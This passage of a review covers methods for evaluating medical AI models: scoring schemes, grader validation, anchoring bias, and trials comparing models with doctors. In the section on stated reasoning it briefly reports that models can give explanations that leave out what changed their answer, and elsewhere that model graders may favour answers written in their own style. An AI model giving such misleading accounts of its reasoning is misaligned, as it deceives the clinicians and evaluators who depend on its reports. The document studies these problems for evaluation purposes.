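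Mehandru and colleagues also depart from the usual advice by asking a series of linked questions about each patient. Fournier and colleagues recommend against this because a mistake on one question can affect the next, so the answers are not independent. But linked questions make the test more like emergency medicine, where doctors build on their earlier judgements.

### Objections to script concordance scoring

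The most damaging objection, raised by Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, is that answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers near the middle. They re-analysed an earlier test and found that someone who chose 0 for every question would have beaten most of the people who used the scale properly. They concluded that nobody should use this form of partial-credit scoring.

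The objection matters for comparisons between models and doctors. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' poor results to overconfidence. If that means they choose −2 and +2 too often, the scoring method may explain some of the gap between them and the doctors. Researchers could check by rescoring the answers with only three categories: less likely, no change and more likely. A model that shifts its estimates in the right direction but too far would then do about as well as the doctors.

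Partial credit can also reward contradictory beliefs. If eight doctors on a panel answer +1 and seven answer −1, then +1 earns 1 point and −1 earns 0.88, while the cautious answer, 0, earns nothing.

The choice of panel also affects the scores, though only slightly in one large study. *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same 985 students against different panels of 20 doctors. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of trainees, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with experienced ones. A pass mark of 67 would therefore set a different standard with each panel.

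The test also does not establish that a panel is right. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 specialists in the care of older people, acknowledges that its scores measure agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard.

### Changing a fact in the case

An altered-case test relies less on written explanations. Researchers change one fact in a case and check whether the model's conclusion changes as an expert's would. Suppose the stroke patient had developed his fever and cough at home, the day before he was admitted. *Streptococcus pneumoniae* would then be a much better answer. If a model gives this answer for both versions, its answer probably doesn't depend on the week in hospital, even if its explanation mentions it.

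Some changes to a case, such as a different patient name or test results in a different order, should not affect the diagnosis. If the model's diagnosis changes anyway, the model is responding to something irrelevant. Experts need to answer both versions of every case, because an edit that looks irrelevant may matter. Changing a patient's job from teacher to farmer, for instance, makes some lung infections more likely.

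Bedi and colleagues' altered exam questions and the cases in *MedEinst* are tests of this type. A diagnosis with plenty of other support may rightly stay the same when one fact changes, but a scale like the one in the script concordance test can detect a smaller change in confidence.

In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) looked for consistency across different patients instead of edited versions of one. The study used 750 explanations that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote for 50 difficult published cases. A language model converted each explanation into a graph, in which points represent findings and diagnoses, and arrows represent the links between them. In the pneumonia case, one arrow might run from "a week in hospital" to "*Streptococcus pneumoniae*", marked as evidence against it.

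Experienced doctors are thought to reuse mental templates for familiar kinds of problem. If models did the same, the graphs of their reasoning should look more alike for two similar cases than for two unrelated ones. Average similarity was almost the same, at 0.475 for similar cases and 0.472 for dissimilar ones. Two graphs made from the same explanation scored 0.825, so the measure could detect strong similarity. Graphs from two models were also about as alike when both got a case right (0.488) as when both got it wrong (0.484).

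This suggests that models can diagnose well without following a consistent pattern of reasoning, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. About 89% of the similarity score came from the general form of the graphs, such as the mix of arrow types, and only about 0.3% came from shared findings and diagnoses. On content alone, similar cases overlapped slightly more than dissimilar ones, but the content measure was so unreliable that two graphs of the same explanation scored only 0.43.

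The groups of similar cases were also broad. Two patients with diseases of the same organ may have little else in common, especially when a journal chose their cases for being unusual. No doctors wrote explanations for the same cases, so it is unknown whether theirs would have been more consistent. Patel presents the result as evidence against detectable templates, not as proof that none exist. Still, the result gives evaluators a reason not to approve a model after checking its reasoning on one typical case.

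### Does the stated reasoning explain the answer?

A model's stated reasoning may leave out what produced its answer. Suppose someone adds a line to the pneumonia case saying that a senior colleague suspects *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. A model that had chosen *Staphylococcus aureus* switches to the colleague's answer, but its explanation mentions only the cough and the X-ray. Every sentence in the explanation could be true, and an expert marking it could not tell that the colleague's opinion had changed the answer.

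To measure how often this happens, researchers run each case with and without the extra line, then count how many explanations mention the line in the cases where the answer changes. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that only experiments that alter the evidence or the reasoning can show whether a stated explanation produced the answer. High marks on their rubric, or on any of the written measures above, cannot show this.

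Recent experiments give reason to doubt that a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Patel cites a 2026 study by Basu and Chakraborty, which found that researchers could often remove individual steps from a model's reasoning without changing its answer. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which models often wrongly predicted how a change to the prompt would affect their own replies. A model that cannot predict this is unlikely to give a reliable account of what influenced its replies.

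A step can still be part of the real reasoning when removing it doesn't change the answer. The stroke patient's fever supports a diagnosis of pneumonia, but so do the X-ray and the cough, and a doctor would reach the same diagnosis if any one of the three were missing. Removing steps one at a time will therefore make some accurate explanations look irrelevant to the answer. A hint that changes the answer but isn't mentioned is much stronger evidence of a misleading explanation, because the explanation leaves out something that affected the answer.

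Even an explanation that did not produce the answer can be useful. A doctor who reads that a white cell count of 8,900 is raised can see the mistake and treat the rest with more caution. Written reasoning can also affect what a model does next. In *ER-Reason*, adding a physician's explanation to the prompt substantially changed the models' answers. A model's own explanation may not have the same effect, but this result is a reason to test for it before dismissing the explanation. Jiang and colleagues recommend treating models' explanations of their own reasoning as supplementary evidence. This seems right for high-stakes uses, because a bad explanation is a good reason to reject an answer but a good one is only a weak reason to accept it.

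Experts' explanations have a similar problem. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, argue that much of a doctor's reasoning is tacit, meaning the doctor cannot fully put it into words. Clinical notes leave out more, because doctors write them under time pressure and partly for billing. Their survey of 39 physicians supports the view that notes capture only part of the reasoning, but it relies on doctors to describe their own thinking, which the paper argues they cannot fully do.

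The reference steps in a set like MedThink-Bench may therefore be a tidy justification of the answer rather than a record of how a doctor would have found it. This is more likely because the questions came with answer keys. A sound justification may be enough for teaching or for checking an argument. But a model that reasons differently shouldn't lose marks on the assumption that the written steps show how experts think.

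Altered cases can test doctors as well as models. Researchers could show a doctor two versions of the same case several weeks apart, mixed in with other cases, and ask for a decision and an explanation each time. If the doctor's decision changes with a detail that neither explanation mentions, the stated reasoning is incomplete. The evaluators should then add that detail to the reference steps or ask the panel whether it ought to matter.

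## Who should do the grading, and can a model do it?

Unless a test has fixed answers, someone has to judge what the model wrote, and the result can depend on when they see it. Experts can record their own view of a case before seeing the model's answer, or they can read the answer first and then approve or reject it. Doctors often supervise systems already in use the second way, as in Utah's staged approval of AI prescribing. But approving or rejecting answers is a poor way to measure a model's accuracy, because people tend to accept plausible answers they would not have reached themselves.

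### Judging before or after seeing the model's answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this effect with 410 online workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a majority vote decided each label. Without help, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them.

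GPT-4's labels stayed the same, but its F1 score, a measure of agreement, was 0.47 against the labels workers chose unaided and 0.79 against those they chose with suggestions. The suggestions did not save time. Some of the extra agreement may be legitimate, since a suggestion can remind people of a label they overlooked. The rest is probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The workers were not experts and many of the labels were open to interpretation, so specialists might be less swayed by suggestions.

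*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller effect among 19 veterinary radiologists, who read 40 X-rays of dogs with an AI tool. Radiologists who saw the tool's output from the start accepted 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who gave their own reading first and could then revise it. On findings that experts usually agree about, seeing the output first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the tool was right, but lowered it from 66% to 62% when the tool was wrong. Seeing the output first had almost no effect on findings that needed immediate care. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image, so judging first took little or no extra time.

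Anchoring can be much stronger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. If these radiologists had graded the AI for a validation study, many of its errors would have counted as agreement with experts.

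When reviewers have all seen the model's labels, those labels can raise their agreement with each other as well as with the model, so comparing the two rates does not correct for anchoring. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five workers accepted 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on screen. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three experts who checked a model's annotations of 25 records of AI reasoning agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. The experts appear to have reviewed the annotations rather than written their own, in which case anchoring could have raised both figures.

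Reviewing only the disagreements causes a similar bias. Ismail and colleagues had an expert and three models grade each answer, and sent a grade back to the expert whenever at least two of the models disagreed with it. This is a good way to catch slips, but an expert who reconsiders only those grades can only move towards the models. The models matched the expert on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 grades, but the paper does not state whether agreement was measured before or after the expert's review. Including some undisputed grades in the review would show how often experts change their minds anyway.

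Models also anchor on people's judgements. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports on a trial in which a model and a clinician diagnosed the same cases. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses matched the model's 48% of the time when the model had seen the clinician's diagnoses first, and 3% of the time when it had not. An automated grader should therefore never see the expert's grade.

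### What blinding can hide

Blinding graders to who wrote each answer removes one source of bias. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's blinded test of professional work in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Professionals saw a work request and its files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one by a human expert and the others by models. Work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied with the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons on a set of 220 tasks.

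The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A professional who recognised these habits could have favoured or penalised the model's work, perhaps without meaning to.

To blind the graders in the MYCIN study, Yu and colleagues put every prescription into a standard format. That works for a drug and a dose, but in a slide presentation the layout is part of the work, and Claude did particularly well on appearance. When researchers cannot standardise the answers, they can ask graders to guess which one came from a machine. If the guesses are better than chance, the blinding has partly failed, and the researchers can check whether the grades depend on the guess.

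Even perfect blinding leaves a grader's tastes intact. Someone who prefers long, confident answers will still prefer them without knowing who wrote them.

### Checking graders against physicians

Expert grading is slow, and each GDPval comparison took over an hour. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, so OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether a reply meets each one. OpenAI tested this grader on 29,511 judgements that between two and five physicians had also made. Ismail and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 and beat the average physician in five of the seven themes.

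*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical models, reports that physicians scored 0.672 against one another. The grader scored 0.709, so it is about as consistent with physicians as they are with each other on these judgements. That score is still not high, because random guessing would score about 0.5. The test covered only the 34 criteria in HealthBench Consensus, not the thousands written for individual conversations.

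Two graders can also do equally well on such a test and still give different scores. *MeditronFO* tested another grader, Gemma-4-31B, on the same judgements, and it scored 0.698. When Gemma graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the results were 6.9 points above OpenAI's published score on the full benchmark, 11.6 points above on HealthBench Hard and 6.4 points below on Consensus. A hospital that sets an accuracy threshold on such a score also has to choose one grader and keep using it.

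Zhao and colleagues tested their grader on 159 of their real laboratory cases, for which three senior physicians independently made 1,296 judgements about one model's answers. The grader's agreement with the physicians' majority vote, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.861. When each physician was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician breaking ties, the average kappa was 0.810.

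Such comparisons can favour the machine if it is measured against a majority vote and people against individuals, since a majority vote removes some random error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that switching from individual coders to their majority vote raised models' measured agreement by 0.08 on average, on a scale similar to kappa. Zhao and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they, in effect, also measured people against a majority of three, made up of two colleagues and a tie-breaker.

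The results by stage, measured by macro-F1, are more informative than the average.

| What the criterion checks | Grader | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Picking out relevant information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Matching the case to medical evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |
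| Avoiding critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |

Physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, with individual kappas between 0.48 and 0.69. The grader's higher score there doesn't show better judgement, because the reference is unreliable. The grader did worse than the physicians only on critical errors, which matter most for safety. That gap could be due to chance, since the grader's interval ran from 0.825 to 0.970.

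Zhao and colleagues had decided to accept the grader if its score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included their average. The second condition is too lenient, because a smaller study produces a wider interval, which makes it easier for the grader to pass. A non-inferiority test avoids this by requiring the whole interval to stay above a limit set in advance.

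*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on AI-written hospital discharge summaries. For each of 30 patients, physicians chose three facts the summary had to contain, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. A jury of ten models voted on whether each fact was present, and seven physicians judged the same summaries. The researchers would accept the jury if its kappa was no more than 0.10 below a single physician's.

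For summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa against the physicians' majority was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.29, so the jury passed the non-inferiority test. For summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the jury's lead was only 0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.15. That interval crosses the non-inferiority limit, although the paper reports non-inferiority with p < 0.001. Judging by the interval alone, p would be about 0.03, which is much weaker evidence.

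The task of finding three named facts in a summary is also easy to define. The physicians did not validate the jury's separate search for contradictions. Neither check would detect a missing fact that nobody had listed.

GDPval's grader had a harder task because it had to choose between whole pieces of work. It agreed with professionals 65.7% of the time, while professionals agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, with half credit given when only one side called a tie. Tossing a coin would score 50%, so the grader achieved only about three-quarters of the professionals' improvement over chance. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which needed internet access or software it could not run. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert grading.

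### Objections to automated graders

A grader may make the same errors as the model it grades. The three models that Ismail and colleagues used as graders had also answered the cases, and all three answers missed 55 of the 108 most important criteria. A model that overlooks a danger when answering will probably not notice when another answer leaves it out. Written criteria help a great deal because the grader only has to check for points an expert has already identified, but they don't protect against mistakes the experts did not anticipate.

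Using several model graders from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) found that model judges from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time on GDPval tasks, but experts still have to determine whether the shared verdicts are right.

Model graders may also give higher scores to answers written in a style like their own. GDPval's grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with professionals about the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. Professionals also agreed less with one another about the better models' work, which may explain part of the drop. The usual precaution is to use a grader from a developer whose models are not in the test. Zhao and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, which was not among the ten systems they tested, but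 another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was.

Style is also easier to judge than substance. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, compared a trained grader with clinicians on 521 pairs of answers. Where both had a preference, they chose the same answer 100% of the time for clarity and 97% for organisation, but only 72% for clinical accuracy and completeness. Pooling the three would give 86% and hide the weaker agreement on accuracy. Accuracy should therefore be scored separately, and the grader should have to pass on that score alone.

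High average agreement can hide failures on rare, severe items. Suppose 20 of 1,000 judgements concern dangerous mistakes. A grader that is right on 950 of the other 980 but catches only 10 of the 20 dangerous mistakes still agrees with experts 96% of the time. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports uneven performance in a real case. The model agreed with human reviewers on 93.7% of questions about heart patients' follow-up calls, but on only 82.7% of those about whether the patient had been in hospital. When it reported surgery, it was wrong a quarter of the time.

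Evaluators can report severe items separately and test the grader on many more of them, for example by inserting known dangerous mistakes into otherwise good answers and counting how many the grader catches. They also need to record how bad each failure is, because a win rate counts a catastrophic failure the same as a loss over formatting. When other professionals re-examined the GPT-5 work that had lost in GDPval, they called about 3% of it catastrophic.

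Finally, a grader that works on one model's answers may not work on another's. Zhao and colleagues validated their grader only on answers by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then used it to rank ten systems. This is risky because a grader's performance can change with the model it grades. Grolleau and colleagues found that the same jury's lead over a single physician fell from 0.15 to 0.02 when a different model wrote the summaries. The solution is to have experts grade a sample of answers from every system, and to repeat this when a system or the grader changes.

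Spot checks by experts address part of every objection, if the experts grade before seeing the model's verdict. Prediction-powered inference can correct the average score by using experts' grades on a random sample to estimate the model's bias. Experts should also read every answer that the model marks as dangerous, and an extra sample of the high-risk answers that it passes. With these checks, a model can reasonably do most of the routine matching of answers to written criteria. If the experts find a dangerous answer that the model passed, they should take over grading that type of case until they know how many others it missed.

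## What have comparisons with doctors found?

One of the most widely reported comparisons of language models with doctors is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). It describes six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series, models from late 2024 that work through a problem before answering. Five experiments tested o1-preview on written cases, and the sixth tested the later o1 on the records of real emergency patients.

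### The six experiments

The table gives the main results for four of the experiments. Attending physicians are fully qualified hospital doctors, and residents are still training.

| Task | Model | Doctors | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks for written reasoning, 20 teaching cases | 78 of 80 | Attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 | Yes |
| Managing patients, 5 cases (median score) | 89% | 34% | Yes |
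| Diagnosis, 6 unpublished cases (median score) | 97% | 74% | No |
| 76 emergency patients, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% | Yes, for at least one comparison |
| The same patients, after the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% and 52.6% | Yes, for at least one comparison |
| The same patients, on admission | 81.6% | 78.9% and 69.7% | No |

In another experiment, o1-preview listed possible diagnoses for 143 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The correct diagnosis was on its list in 78.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 70.7% to 84.8%) and came first in 52%. On 101 of these cases, it also did better than doctors from an earlier study, whether judged on the first diagnosis or the first ten. Some of the published answers may have been in the model's training data. It listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training data ended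 and 73.5% of later ones. Chance could easily explain that gap, but there were too few later cases (about 34) to rule out some benefit from memorisation.

The 20 teaching cases were scored on the R-IDEA scale, which rewards a complete written explanation. They also came with lists of dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The model's first list of possible diagnoses typically included 92% of these, not significantly more than the doctors' lists did.

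The gap was widest on the five cases about managing patients. Doctors scored 34% with ordinary reference sources and 41% with help from GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. After allowing for differences between cases, o1-preview was 48.4 percentage points ahead of the doctors without AI (interval 38.3 to 58.5). On the six unpublished cases, its estimated advantage was 20.2 points (interval −0.4 to 40.9). The second interval is wide enough to include both no advantage and a very large one because the model answered only six cases, once each.

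The remaining written experiment compared o1-preview with 553 clinicians from an earlier study, who had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the *Science* paper, gives 12 of these estimates. The model's average error was smaller than the clinicians' on 11 of them. After a positive heart stress test, for example, the true probability of disease was between 2% and 11%. The model's median estimate was 10.9% and the clinicians' was 70%. But after a positive urine test, where the true probability of infection was at most 8.3%, the model's estimate was 90% and the clinicians' was 80%.

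### The emergency patients

The emergency experiment gives the best evidence of the six, because the model and the doctors judged the same patients from the same records at about the same time. The team drew patients at random from two weeks of admissions at a Boston hospital. At each of three stages, o1 and two attending physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians then marked whether each list contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it. The blinding worked, as these reviewers rarely offered a guess about whether a list came from a person or a model.

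On arrival, the model succeeded with 51 of the 76 patients and the two doctors with 42 and 38. On admission, the model succeeded with 62 and the doctors with 60 and 53. The hospital admitted all the patients, so the results don't cover people it sent home. The baseline comes from only two doctors, who specialised in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and read notes about patients they had never met. The physicians who marked the lists gave the same score only 54% of the time before they discussed their differences, though Cohen's kappa was a moderate 0.51.

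### Did the scoring reward long lists?

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, Allen Lim argues that the scoring favoured a model that lists everything over a doctor who names only what matters. One question in the management cases asked how to investigate unexplained weight loss. Answers could earn 19 points across 22 items and lost none for unnecessary tests. An abdominal scan earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food. In one of the journal puzzles, the model suggested more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The physicians still marked the plan as "helpful", one step below full marks.

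Lim points out that the model's lead was largest where the scoring gave the most credit for lists, and small or absent elsewhere. The management cases fit this pattern well. However, GPT-4 can also produce long lists on request, and it scored about the same as the doctors. Thoroughness alone therefore wasn't enough for a high score, although o1-preview may have written more than GPT-4 did.

The other experiments fit Lim's argument less well. He counts the dangerous diagnoses as a test of focused judgement, but a longer list would have caught more of them, so by his argument the model should have clearly won there. He also treats the six unpublished cases as showing little or no advantage, but that experiment was too small to tell. Listing more diagnoses doesn't help when the answer is a single probability, yet the model's estimates were usually closer than the clinicians'. The model also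 beat doctors on the journal puzzles when only the first diagnosis counted.

In the emergency experiment, each list could include at most five diagnoses. A doctor who listed only two was still at some disadvantage, but a model could not win by listing thirty. Lim stresses that the model's lead had shrunk by admission, when more information was available. Another possible reason is that the records by then included the treating doctors' own assessment and plan, which the model and both physicians could read, and this shared hint would bring their scores closer together.

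Lim's objection to the comparison groups is harder to answer. In five of the six experiments, the doctors' results came from earlier studies that used the same cases, but different people had marked the answers, sometimes years before. Long answers and the change of markers probably inflated the 55-point gap on the management cases, but nobody can calculate by how much from the published results. Marking old and new answers together, with a limit on length and a penalty for unnecessary tests, would settle much of the argument.

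Brodeur and colleagues claim less in *Science* than they did in the earlier version, which called the model's performance "superhuman". They describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go. The experiments covered only text, only internal and emergency medicine, and only six of the dozens of tasks that make up clinical reasoning. They tested the model alone, not doctors working with it. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the result "does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". He thinks the most obvious use is to warn doctors who may be about to make a mistake.

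### Why another study found models weak at early diagnosis

The comparison of 21 models that Mass General Brigham publicised came out two weeks before the *Science* paper and seemed to show nearly the opposite. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on 29 cases from an online medical manual, giving it the facts in stages. The models did best on the final diagnosis. They did worst on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions.

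The difference in scoring explains much of the contrast. Rao and colleagues counted a question as failed unless the model chose every correct option and no incorrect one. If a model judges each of seven options correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get the whole question right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The *Science* study counted a list of diagnoses as a success if the right one was anywhere on it. A list of five that included the right diagnosis and one implausible one would pass in the *Science* study but fail under Rao and colleagues' scoring.

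Rao and colleagues also report average accuracy, which ranged from 81% to 90% across the models. It was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the failure rate suggests. Their main score, PrIME-LLM, also exaggerates differences. It is the area enclosed by a model's five scores on a radar chart, as a share of the area for perfect scores. A model that scored 88% on everything would get 0.77 (0.88²), and one that scored 80% would get 0.64. PrIME-LLM and average accuracy still ranked the models in almost the same order.

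Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The failure rate they report for the models can't show this, because a model also fails if it keeps too many possibilities open. They didn't compare the models with doctors. They also switched off reasoning modes where these were optional, so the results probably understate what those models can do.

Doctors do outperform AI models in some comparisons. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a prenatal diagnosis exam on which ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got perfect scores on matching questions. On questions built around a patient, however, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician. The comparison included only two physicians, so the gap may reflect one very good doctor more than doctors in general.

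A small change in scoring can decide whether a model passes. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting a dangerous complication of bleeding around the brain. The model gave exact probabilities, while the specialists chose from four levels of risk. The model was non-inferior to the specialists in all three phases of the illness. When the researchers converted its probabilities to the same four levels, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase.

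### Harm from what a model leaves out

Accuracy scores count forgetting a leaflet and forgetting an antibiotic as equal mistakes. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) instead asked doctors how much harm each mistake could do. They chose 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, covering ten specialties, and altered details to protect patients' privacy. For each case they compiled about 42 possible actions, some sensible and some not. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

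A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harm of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the action would do more harm than good, so recommending it is a harm of commission. For a simple urinary infection, failing to prescribe an antibiotic would be a harm of omission, and prescribing an opioid for the pain would be a harm of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors considered it severe.

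The 2026 update covers 20 notable recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Every model did worse when the researchers added irrelevant details, such as an unrelated item in the patient's medical history.

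For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary adviser who never recommended anything. This adviser risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model did. The result is a reminder that waiting months for a specialist is not safe. But outperforming this adviser is a very low standard, because the doctor who asked the question would normally do something.

The figures describe what might happen if someone followed the advice as though it were complete, not how many patients would be hurt. Wu and colleagues say their automated grader often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the patient's own doctor. The scoring only partly addresses Lim's complaint. It penalises harmful recommendations, but many wasteful ones fall in the middle of the scale, where actions carry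 no harm rating.

The same paper reports a randomised study of 101 American doctors. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, and the improvement was larger among those who used it. But they still scored lower than leading models working alone. Doctors often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's. Completeness may again explain part of the gap between doctors and models, since a busy doctor writes a shorter plan than a chatbot does.

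### Trials with patients in Kenya

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model during real patient visits. Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. In 2024, Penda added a button to its medical records system that sent the visit's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice.

Penda's staff reviewed the advice from 100 visits and found nothing unsafe in the 99 that had enough documentation to assess. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians later found potentially harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). At that rate, the probability of finding none in 99 visits is about 1 in 3,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The panel may have used a stricter definition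 of harm, since it rated only 37 of the 115 as major concerns. Clinicians followed the potentially harmful advice at least partly in 67 of those visits, and follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. In 118 other visits, the tool helped to reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes.

Penda then redesigned the tool to check each visit automatically. A green signal meant no concerns, a yellow one offered optional advice, and a red one opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random. A group of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

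| Type of error | Reduction with the tool (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the raters found diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 49% and 57%. Pairs of raters agreed poorly about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement usually makes a real difference harder to detect instead of creating a false one, so the poor agreement isn't a good reason to dismiss the result.

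A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes. The tool prompted clinicians to record missing details, and a fuller note can make care look better even if the clinician treated the patient the same way. That could explain some of the large improvement in history-taking, but it is less likely to explain the drop in wrong prescriptions that the study also found. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

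The benefit also depended on persuading clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved red warnings fell from 35–40% to about 20%. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

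A separate randomised trial began a few days later and followed almost every patient. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each event counted as treatment failure.

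Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the rest. The trial therefore gives no clear evidence that the tool helped patients, though it makes a large effect in either direction unlikely.

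The physicians again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group. Most patients at such clinics recover anyway, which may be why the better-rated decisions produced no visible benefit. Many clinicians also made limited use of the advice. The physicians considered 92% of the 1,000 red warnings they reviewed mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice completely in only 20% of these visits and ignored it in 23%. Unlike in the earlier study, they received no extra encouragement to use it.

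### What each design can support

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Whether a model can solve a problem once someone has gathered the facts | How it copes with real records |
| Real records, with doctors judging the same patients | Whether it matches doctors who read the same notes | How it compares with a doctor who examines the patient |
| Doctors randomised to use a model on written cases | Whether access to it improves their plans | Whether they would use it the same way in a busy clinic |
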